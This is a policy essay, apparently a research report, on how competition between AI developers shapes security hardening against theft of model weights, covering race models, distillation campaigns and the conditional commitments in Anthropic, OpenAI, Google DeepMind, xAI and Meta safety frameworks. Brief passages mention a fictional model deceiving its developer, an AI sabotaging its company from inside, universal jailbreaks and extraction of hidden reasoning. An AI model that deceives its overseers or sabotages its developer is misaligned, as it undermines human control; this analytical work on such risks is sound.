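Some hardening, such as handing out hardware security keys, takes almost no time. But an air gap or a ban on unsigned code slows research, and hiring more security staff does not remove the delay. Hardening therefore slows research mainly when it is meant to stop state attackers.

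ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that each step up in capability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so a laboratory that gives up some of its chips falls back less than one might expect. The article cites an IFP estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which by itself should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead. At that rate, a laboratory that gave up a fifth of its computing power for security would lose about one month of its lead.

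A delay also slows any rival that learns by copying. Suppose Chinese developers gain about six months by following American models, and American laboratories start holding back each new model for an extra six months. ChinaTalk argues that the Chinese developers would then lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change. This argument doesn't apply to a competitor that is as advanced as the laboratory and does its own research.

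The premise that the harm falls on outsiders is only partly true. They may suffer most of the damage, but the developer loses its lead over whoever now has the copy, and it may care a great deal about that.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing teams would give up to build a powerful AI first. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

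A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams, none of which knows anyone's capability, and all choose the same *s*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance when:

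*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams racing to build AI, each choosing a safety level without knowing any team's capability. That level equals μ (how much capability matters relative to safety in winning the race) divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity (how much each minds a rival winning). If the result is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and μ equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams, four in five do.

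The table gives the probability of disaster from their equations, depending on what the teams know.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. A larger μ does too, because capability then matters more and cutting corners helps less. Ignorance of capabilities is safest in every row. When everyone knows all the capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a narrow lead takes large risks.

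The model explains why teams neglect precautions against a disaster that would hurt all of them equally. Theft of AI model weights instead helps one rival and hurts the leader, so the model fits security hardening well only where the developer expects a theft to harm mainly others.

### What rivals know about each other

Hardening also hides a laboratory's progress from rivals through compartments and closed networks. According to Armstrong and colleagues, this could make a race safer. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reached a more complicated answer in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* by letting luck affect who wins. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely. A leader with a half-point advantage wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 99% at a decisiveness of 10.

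Rivals who learn each other's capabilities may relax if they find they are far apart, or cut corners if they find they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so in most races it is safer for everyone's capabilities to be public than for each side to know only its own. They cite Einstein's remark that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

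People in a laboratory experiment also responded to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. In each round, a safe move took a player forward one step and an unsafe move one and a half, but unsafe moves raised the player's own risk of a setback. The planned tests did not support the idea that a higher maximum risk or a player's attitude to risk changed behaviour. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe moves after an opponent had done so. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but that result was weaker. Unlike AI laboratories, which can seldom see each other's security, the players could see each other's moves.

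Whether rivals can see each other matters even more if they want to stop together. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which quotes both men, shows that rivals may not need an enforceable agreement to stop together.

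In one model, two firms develop a technology that could cause a disaster and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm continues as long as the next step raises its profits by a larger percentage than the chance of disaster. If another month of work adds 3% to profits and carries a 1% risk, the firm continues, but at a 4% risk it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too. If each can see the other perfectly, one firm can stop first, knowing that its rival will notice and prefer to stop as well. Both may continue until the disaster happens if news of a stop travels too slowly, or if each suspects that the other would never stop.

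These conditions are harder to meet for hardening. A competitor can see that a laboratory has not released a model, but it can't easily check whether the laboratory has isolated its research network, since better isolation also hides more from outsiders.

Rivals might also have something to trade. *The IAEA Solution* describes pacts in which the country that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can hold without an outside enforcer because each side gains by keeping it. A developer cannot force its rivals to harden their security, but it may be able to influence their choices through such a trade.

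### A lead that can be stolen

The opposite argument is that competition gives a developer a reason to harden, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories were leaving their secrets open to China, and that a secure lead would give the United States time to make dangerous systems safe. He also accepted that competition can discourage security, because a laboratory that slowed its work by 10% to improve security might fall behind other American laboratories, even though the country would be better off if all of them did so.

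In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China steals the weights of a leading American model in early 2027, and the US government then helps the developer tighten its security. Later that year, the developer finds signs that a newer model is deceiving it and has to decide whether to slow down while a Chinese project is only about two months behind.

The scenario is fiction, but players in simulation games have run into the same problem. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of weights or research secrets was among the most common events in the games. It often surprised players near the end, when they learned that their earlier successes might not matter. The games show what people expect from a race, which is weaker evidence than a record of real thefts.

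Armstrong and colleagues' model gives this argument some support. If everyone knows who is ahead, and the leader's safety level depends on its lead, a theft that halves the lead also halves the safety level. But a leader that hardens its systems has to spend the time it gains on safety, because if it races just as fast, it protects its profits without making its next model any safer.

Amodei similarly wrote in September 2026 that democracies could slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible.

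### An illustration with two kinds of rival

In a hypothetical example, a developer leads its rival by six months. Hardening would set the developer back by 1.8 months over a year and cut the chance of theft from 50% to 20%. A successful theft would wipe out the whole lead.

| | Chance of theft | Lead if nobody steals the model | Expected lead over a rival that steals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 50% | 6 months | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 months |
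| Hardening | 20% | 4.2 months | 0.8 × 4.2 = 3.36 months |

Hardening increases a developer's expected lead over a foreign rival by about 11 days if the rival's government steals on its behalf. In that case, hardening is worthwhile only if the chance of theft without it is above 44%. It also shortens the developer's lead over a domestic rival from 6 months to 4.2, with no benefit in return if that rival does not steal.

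Most leading developers face both kinds of rival. Hardening gains this developer 0.36 months against the foreign rival but loses it 1.8 months against the domestic one, so it will harden only if it values a month's lead over the foreign rival at least five times as much as a month's lead over the domestic one. A company that competes mainly for American customers may well value the domestic lead more. If its domestic rivals had to harden too and lost the same 1.8 months, it would keep its six-month lead over them and still gain against the foreign rival.

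The gain is small, so modest changes to the assumptions can reverse it:

- **The thief may still be behind.** It needs chips and skilled staff to make use of the model. If a theft leaves the developer with more than 1.2 months of its lead, hardening no longer pays.
- **The attacker may try harder.** *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) models a contest in which both sides invest in AI, and finds that a defender's spending can raise the attacker's return on its own. If the chance of theft after hardening were 30% instead of 20%, the expected lead would be 2.94 months, slightly worse than doing nothing.
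- **The rival may slow down too.** If it learns by copying and loses half as much time as the developer, hardening costs only 0.9 months of lead, and the expected lead rises to 4.08 months.

The calculation counts only the developer's lead and leaves out the harm to outsiders, which would strengthen the case for hardening.

### If someone else would do it anyway

Under the marginal-risk argument, one developer's restraint achieves little because others would create the same risk anyway. For security, this would mean that a state unable to steal a model from one laboratory will steal a similar one from another, or build its own a few months later.

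Suppose three laboratories have equally good models, and a state tries to steal each one. Each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, or 20% if the laboratory has hardened its security.

| Laboratories that have hardened | Chance that the state gets at least one model | Reduction from the last one to harden |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | |
| One | 80% | 7.5 points |
| Two | 68% | 12 points |
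| Three | 48.8% | 19.2 points |

The argument has some force for the laboratory that hardens first. It cuts its own risk of theft by 30 points, but the state's chance of getting a model falls by only 7.5 points. Each later laboratory to harden lowers that chance by more than the one before. If all three decide that their own effort is nearly useless, none hardens, and the state's chance stays at 87.5% instead of falling to about 49%.

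The argument is much weaker for a laboratory that is clearly ahead, because no other laboratory has an equally good model to steal. The state might still build its own later, but the delay is useful. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to extend its lead over China partly to gain more time to manage risks. For example, software makers could use the extra months to fix flaws that the new model can find.

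Critics have mostly attacked a broader version of the argument, that the United States cannot slow AI development because China would carry on. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. She thinks fear of losing makes people overrate China's advantages. For instance, they point to China's electricity, although its developers mainly lack advanced chips and memory. They also worry about talent, but of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025.

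If no lead is ever large enough, there will never be a good time to harden. However, Qian does not rule out that a rival could overtake a laboratory that slows down. A developer can address both concerns by deciding in advance how much of its lead it is willing to give up for security.

Some people who use the argument don't act as if they fully believe it. 80,000 Hours notes that David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that every month counted because the United States was only six to nine months ahead, but pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad. Sacks could reply that selling chips keeps foreign developers dependent on American technology, as Nvidia's chief executive has argued. But someone who supports selling a rival the means to catch up can't easily argue that a few weeks of hardening would be too long a delay.

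### How far behind China is

On Epoch AI's index of general capability, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The index dates models by their public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them. ChinaTalk adds about two months to account for this, making the gap roughly nine months.

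Other reports suggest a much smaller lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) responded to the July release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, though it acknowledged that newer American systems might restore some of the lead. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports a comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which the gap fell to 6% from 10% to 15% over the previous year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned China Daily, put it at around 3%.

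A small percentage gap in scores can still mean a lead of several months. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by eight points on its index since January 2026, or about four months. Leading models score more than 150 on the index, so eight points is only about 5%. The measures come from different tests and can't be converted into each other, but a record-low percentage gap does not show that the lead has disappeared.

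The gap may also be growing again. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reported in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind as export controls and a crackdown on distillation hold them back.

All these figures measure how long ago American models reached the level that Chinese models have now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap and distinguishes it from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower will need to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap matters more for a decision about hardening, because it is the time a thief would save by stealing the weights. It is also harder to estimate, because it depends on how many chips the follower will have and how much its own AI speeds up its research.

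### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can close part of the gap without access to the weights. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, to train their own models on the answers. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic later said that Alibaba alone had exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that China's government rejects such accusations.

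*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the American think tank CNAS, cites an estimate that the first 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens. That is roughly 20 to 60 times as much text as DeepSeek is thought to have used in one stage of training its R1 model, when the model learned to imitate good solutions. The companies also adapted quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, the Chinese company MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

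IFP estimates that Chinese developers would trail American ones by 13 months on computing power alone, but that distillation, the copying of American models' answers, has cut that gap by about half, to 6.5 months. The estimate is rough. CNAS explains that a proper test would require training the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Analysts would also need data that only the Chinese companies have.

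Weight security does not stop competitors from distilling a model from the answers a laboratory sells, so a laboratory could meet every requirement for SL5 and still lose half its lead this way. The large-scale copying that American developers have documented was done through distillation, so it supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead can leak but not the idea that locking down the laboratories would have prevented it. The copy may also be more dangerous than the original, since *Issue Brief* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that distillation can reproduce a model's capabilities without its safety measures.

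Domestic rivals copy answers too. When a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered, "Partly." Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, which quotes the exchange, argues that distillation is standard practice in the industry and that the real offence is breaking into a service or faking an identity to get data the developer meant to hide. A domestic rival that would never steal weights may therefore still catch up by distillation, and hardening the weights would not slow it down.

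Developers have other defences against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, which is especially useful for training. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that its measures have cut the data copiers collect by 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, the share of attempts that recovered hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Both figures come from the companies, and neither covers every way of collecting data. When a model writes software on a customer's own machine, the customer can still see each action it takes. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers can also buy records of conversations from services with legitimate accounts, which are much harder to block.

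These defences make weight security more valuable. Suppose they doubled the lead in the illustration from 6 months to 12. Hardening would then raise the expected lead over a rival that steals from 6 months to 8.16, and it would be worthwhile at any initial chance of theft above 32%, down from 44%. The chance of theft would probably rise as well, because a state that can no longer learn enough from a model's answers has more reason to steal the weights.

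## What AI developers have promised, and on what conditions

Fear of falling behind rivals affects what AI developers promise about security as well as what they do. A developer can promise to protect its models regardless of what others do, or it can make a competitor-contingent commitment, a promise to delay or to protect that applies only under stated conditions about its rivals. Anthropic replaced some of its unconditional promises with conditional ones in 2026. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already allowed themselves to do less if others did less.

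Most of these promises appear in safety frameworks, in which a company lists dangerous capabilities and the protections it plans to have in place when a model reaches those capabilities. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, notes that laws in California, New York and the EU all build on such frameworks, so the wording matters beyond the companies that wrote it.

| Developer and version | Attacker it plans to stop | Capability that triggers protection | Role of rivals |
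|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Non-state attackers, except sophisticated insiders | Significant help with known chemical or biological weapons | None for this protection, but promises to delay for stronger protection depend on them |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | No class named | "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model without them |
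| Google DeepMind, 2025 | From opportunists (SL2) up to most ordinary state operations (SL4) | SL4 applies when a model can automate a whole AI research team | Adoption may depend on what other developers do |
| xAI, August 2025 | A motivated non-state attacker | None, as the promise already applies | No condition in the security promise |
| Meta, February 2025 | No class named | Significant help with a catastrophic attack, or making one possible | Indirect, because the top threshold covers only what the model "uniquely" enables |

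None of these versions contains an unconditional promise to stop a state attacker.

### Anthropic's earlier promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, whatever its rivals were doing.

Anthropic later applied this approach to state attackers. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which would protect its weights from state-level attackers. Anthropic expected that the model might need stronger security than that. But the company had not yet written the ASL-4 standard, and promised only to define the necessary protections before it trained or deployed such a model.

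Anthropic had narrowed other security promises by then. In October 2024 it removed protection against distillation from ASL-2, its basic standard, because the models under that standard had not reached potentially harmful capabilities. This was reasonable in a policy about catastrophic harm, but rivals later used distillation to copy its models on a large scale.

### Why Anthropic left insiders out

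Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers theft by non-state attackers. It originally excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning highly skilled employees whom a state had recruited or coerced. In May 2025, Anthropic widened the exclusion to all state-compromised insiders and to sophisticated insiders acting for anyone else.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that, on weapons, the company was concerned about large numbers of people gaining access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak, which gets past a model's safeguards on almost any question, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also judged that the few employees who might be able to steal the model added little risk. On automated research, it was concerned that an AI system might sabotage the company from inside, which generally doesn't require stealing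 the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had lowered the requirement about a week before announcing that it met the standard. He also pointed out that the exclusion covered employees with access to the systems that process the weights, who are best placed to steal them.

Anthropic's reasoning has a gap, though the timing does not show that it was wrong. A single thief who put the weights online would give everyone a model without safeguards. If each of 100 employees with access to the weights had a 0.1% chance of stealing them in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be almost 10%.

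The exclusion matters even more for protection against states. RAND's experts expected that most ordinary state operations against a company with only basic security would succeed in winning over an employee. Anthropic did not claim that ASL-3 would stop states, but customers who hear only that the company has "ASL-3 security" may not realise that the standard doesn't cover one of the most likely ways to steal the weights.

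### What Anthropic recommends and what it plans

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, separated what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it made the change because of a collective action problem. The total risk from AI depends on many developers, so if a careful one pauses while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

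Anthropic's security recommendations differ greatly from its plans. In version 3.4, it recommends protection roughly at SL4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It recommends about the same for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research. At that point, it also thinks a developer should be able to argue that even a malicious employee with full access, up to the chief executive, would not be much more able to cause a catastrophe.

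For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. For automated research, it promises to fund and complete "moonshot" projects, which explore ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to secure models against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it cannot promise that this research will succeed. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders.

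Even the recommendation may be too weak for the most capable models. Anthropic says a developer should show that theft would not make users backed by "top-tier states" much more likely to cause a catastrophe, but SL4 is not meant to stop the top-priority state operations that these models would attract. The policy partly accounts for this by basing the required security on the strongest plausible attackers.

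Anthropic would exclude from that group anyone bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime, so members of the regime would not need to protect their weights from each other. This could prevent a lot of disruption. But a state can sign an agreement and keep spying, so a laboratory would need very good evidence of compliance before it relaxed its defences.

The current targets are in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026), which the company can change more easily than the policy. Anthropic had chosen and started two moonshot projects by 2 April 2026, and then replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work. *Previous goals* (2026) lists another target that the company met, which was to improve internal testing of safeguards against misuse. Anthropic met it in October, almost three months early. The company describes the roadmap's contents as public goals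 and not hard commitments, and it redacts the public version, partly to avoid helping attackers.

Security has also reduced openness inside Anthropic. Since July 2026, the company has only had to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance. It said some information was sensitive enough to need tighter access controls as the company grew. The change limits how many people could leak the information, but also how many could notice a mistake in the risk assessment.

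### Three scenarios about competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What Anthropic must know | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has such a model or will imminently have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
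| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

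If a competitor is close behind and its security is weak or unknown, neither promise to delay applies, because Anthropic is not clearly in the lead and lacks strong evidence that all its competitors are careful. Yet this is when states would have the most opportunities to steal a model. The third scenario could still require Anthropic to copy a better protection from someone else.

The second scenario becomes less likely as the number of competitors grows, because a single competitor that doesn't provide strong evidence is enough to release Anthropic from the promise. If four rivals have highly capable models and each has an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, the chance that all four will is only 41%.

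If every developer adopted the same appendix, they could all have strong protections, and each would have to keep up with the others. But they could also all have weak protections without any of them having to delay. A clear leader would have to act first, but evenly matched developers could wait for each other indefinitely.

The leader's promise is also limited by the size of its lead. Suppose Anthropic is six months ahead and thinks a lead of less than two months is no longer significant. If its rivals keep working, its promise requires a delay of at most four months. Even RAND's SL3 controls may take six to 12 months to introduce, and protection against states takes longer. The delay would therefore be long enough only if Anthropic had already done most of the work.

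Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know which scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It also says that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic (2026) stated this more clearly in April, but a company can pause whether or not its policy mentions it.

### Has Anthropic reached the threshold?

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met one of these conditions, its threshold for automated research. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain.

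The threshold is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. In Anthropic's example, developers normally triple both their computing power and the efficiency of their methods each year, a combined ninefold improvement. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9).

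This is very hard to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report, which is only 1.5% below two. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that models had not crossed the threshold by then.

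Version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, and therefore protection against states, for a model that crossed a similar threshold. Version 3.4 requires the moonshot research and the other work in Anthropic's plan, and outside review of its risk reports. The determination alone does not trigger the leader's promise to delay, because Anthropic would also have to expect such a model imminently and have clear evidence that no rival was close. Anthropic has not said which future models it means or when it expects them.

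Anthropic was still evaluating the implications in November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is also considering revising its policy again, to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, requires security controls that meet its High standard for a model with High capability. If a model reaches Critical capability, OpenAI must halt further development until it specifies safeguards and security controls adequate for that level.

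If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, the framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that type of capability. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

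The clause makes most sense if a rival publishes its model's weights, since a state could then download that model instead of stealing a similar one from OpenAI. If the rival only sells access, the clause is a weaker reason to relax security, because a state could query the rival's model but wouldn't have its weights, so stealing OpenAI's would still give it something new.

OpenAI's clause requires it to keep its safeguards unless it can confirm that a rival has lowered the standard, while Anthropic's appendix requires it to delay only if it has good evidence that its rivals are far behind or careful. Uncertainty about rivals therefore favours protection under OpenAI's rule and continued development under Anthropic's, though each company judges the evidence itself.

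Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) is the most specific about security levels. It recommends SL2 for models that give significant help with hacking or with biological and other weapons, SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI development, and SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of any AI research team at Google for about the same cost. Google DeepMind presents some of these measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little for society if only one company followed them. But it says its own adoption may depend on whether other companies adopt similar measures.

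xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) is much less ambitious. xAI states that its security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical information about its models, and makes no equivalent claim about states.

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) limits access to the company's most dangerous models to a small number of experts. Meta promises to protect those models from theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A security measure that slowed research enough for Meta to fall behind its competitors might not count as commercially practicable. Meta's highest threshold covers only models that would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack, so it might not cover a model if a rival had already released one that could do the same.

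Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so every company could have improved considerably by copying the others. The scores measure how well the documents manage risk in general, and a company with a poor document might still have good security.

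### Are conditional promises worth having?

Defenders of conditional promises argue that a company will not keep a promise that would ruin it, so nobody should rely on such a promise. Anthropic's history gives this argument some support, because the company withdrew its unconditional promise before it had to build protection against state attackers. A company might keep a more modest promise for longer.

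But a conditional promise leads to a delay only if its conditions are met and the company then keeps it. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of keeping an unconditional promise to delay when the time comes, and a 90% chance of keeping a conditional one if its conditions are met. The conditional promise is more likely to lead to a delay only if the conditions have more than a one-in-three chance of being met. Anthropic's first two scenarios both require strong knowledge of competitors who have good reasons for secrecy, so the chance of meeting their conditions could easily be lower than that.

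Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version makes almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety, he writes, but "They decide what is a good argument." He also objects to calling the roadmap's contents public goals when he thinks even the policy's "commitments" do not really commit the company to anything.

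This is mostly fair for decisions about security, but the policy makes it harder for Anthropic to use rivals as a reason without saying so. If Anthropic goes ahead with a risky model largely because others pose similar risks, its risk report must compare its capabilities and protections with theirs and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report. Mowshowitz himself counts the risk reports, the roadmap and these approvals as the soft commitments that seem to matter most.

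Outside review also helps, but it has limits. METR saw a private version of the August report and publicly disagreed with part of it. But Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's review and, as Zinner notes, withheld forecasts for future models. Readers therefore can't check the basis for the November determination. Checking every competitor's security would be even harder, since few competitors have any reason to let Anthropic inspect it.

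A defender can also argue that a company has more influence on its rivals if it stays at the front. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the approach still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

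In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers the safety practices at the "top" of this race badly inadequate, so he doesn't think they make up for the extra speed. Amodei's admission also weakens the case for conditions on rivals, because if a company in second place can still improve the industry's practices, losing some of its lead to hardening doesn't end its influence.

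A company can promise a delay of fixed length, an option often overlooked in the debate over whether it should promise to stop for as long as necessary or wait for its rivals. On 30 November, Amodei said Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company had also delayed training its next model by six weeks. If a new model arrived every three months, researchers would be without the latest one for this work about 15% of the time.

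The waiting period is not a security measure, but a developer could make the same kind of promise about hardening. It might commit to spending up to two months of its lead on protecting each new generation of models, whatever its rivals do. In that time engineers could move a model into an isolated data centre they had already built, though they could not build a new one. The developer would know the most lead time it could lose, and outsiders with access to the developer could check whether it had kept its word just by comparing dates.

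## What governments can pay for, require or impose

A developer that sets aside two months of its lead for hardening needs a government to check job applicants against secret intelligence files and to make competitors give up two months as well. Governments can pay for protection that companies can't buy, require all companies to meet the same minimum, or order one company to stop what it is doing. In June 2026 the US government offered AI companies help with security and chose a voluntary review scheme over binding rules. Ten days after announcing the scheme, it sent Anthropic an order that led the company to switch off its two best models.

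### Paying for protection

A laboratory may refuse protection that is well worth the money for society as a whole, because much of the benefit goes to outsiders. If $30 million of hardening would save the laboratory only $27 million, a public grant of slightly more than $3 million would make the hardening worthwhile for the laboratory. Nevo gives a military example of the same problem, in which a foreign state plants back doors in an AI system to use in a war, but the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime.

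Much of what Nevo wants the government to provide over two to three years is beyond the reach of a single company. Agencies would release or license anti-tamper technology, including some they have kept secret. Every three months, teams from the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with zero-days, break-ins and insider logins, and the owners would have to fix critical flaws quickly. These attacks would be much closer to a real state operation than a test by hired experts. Intelligence agencies would also warn companies of planned thefts, and speed up security clearances so that someone at the company could read the warnings.

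Nevo proposes small, highly secure data centres that run models but don't train them. In an emergency, they could also take in a model whose developer discovers only after training that it needs protection. Such a centre is easier to justify for a whole industry than for one company. If four developers each have an independent 25% chance of needing one, a private centre would probably go unused, but there is a 68% chance that at least one of them would use a shared centre. Nevo also proposes that the government later own full-scale SL5 centres, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, and run them with private partners.

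*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), draws on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and also recommends public funding, particularly for chips that don't leak signals, safer hardware supply chains and ways to prevent exfiltration. The money would be most useful soon, because designing security into a data centre is simpler and cheaper than adding it afterwards.

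IAPS also wants companies and governments to share information about break-ins and near misses. OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023, because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. A company can easily misjudge this, whereas an intelligence agency might recognise the attacker's methods from another case.

The main weakness of paying for security is that money can meet the expense more easily than it can make up for the delays. If the government gave a laboratory a finished SL5 data centre, researchers would still have to wait for signed code and escorts, and the laboratory might leave the centre empty rather than fall behind a rival. Nevo wants the tools to be ready and leaves open whether companies will later adopt them voluntarily, for a reward or because they are forced to. He is right that having the tools ready doesn't slow anyone down, but the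 dispute about disruption returns when someone has to use them.

Public ownership doesn't guarantee good security either. IAPS notes that foreign actors frequently breach high-security government systems. Nevo would run the centres like the Energy Department's national laboratories. One of these, Los Alamos, stopped almost all its work in 2004, partly because two disks were thought to be missing when they had never existed.

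### Vetting staff against secret files

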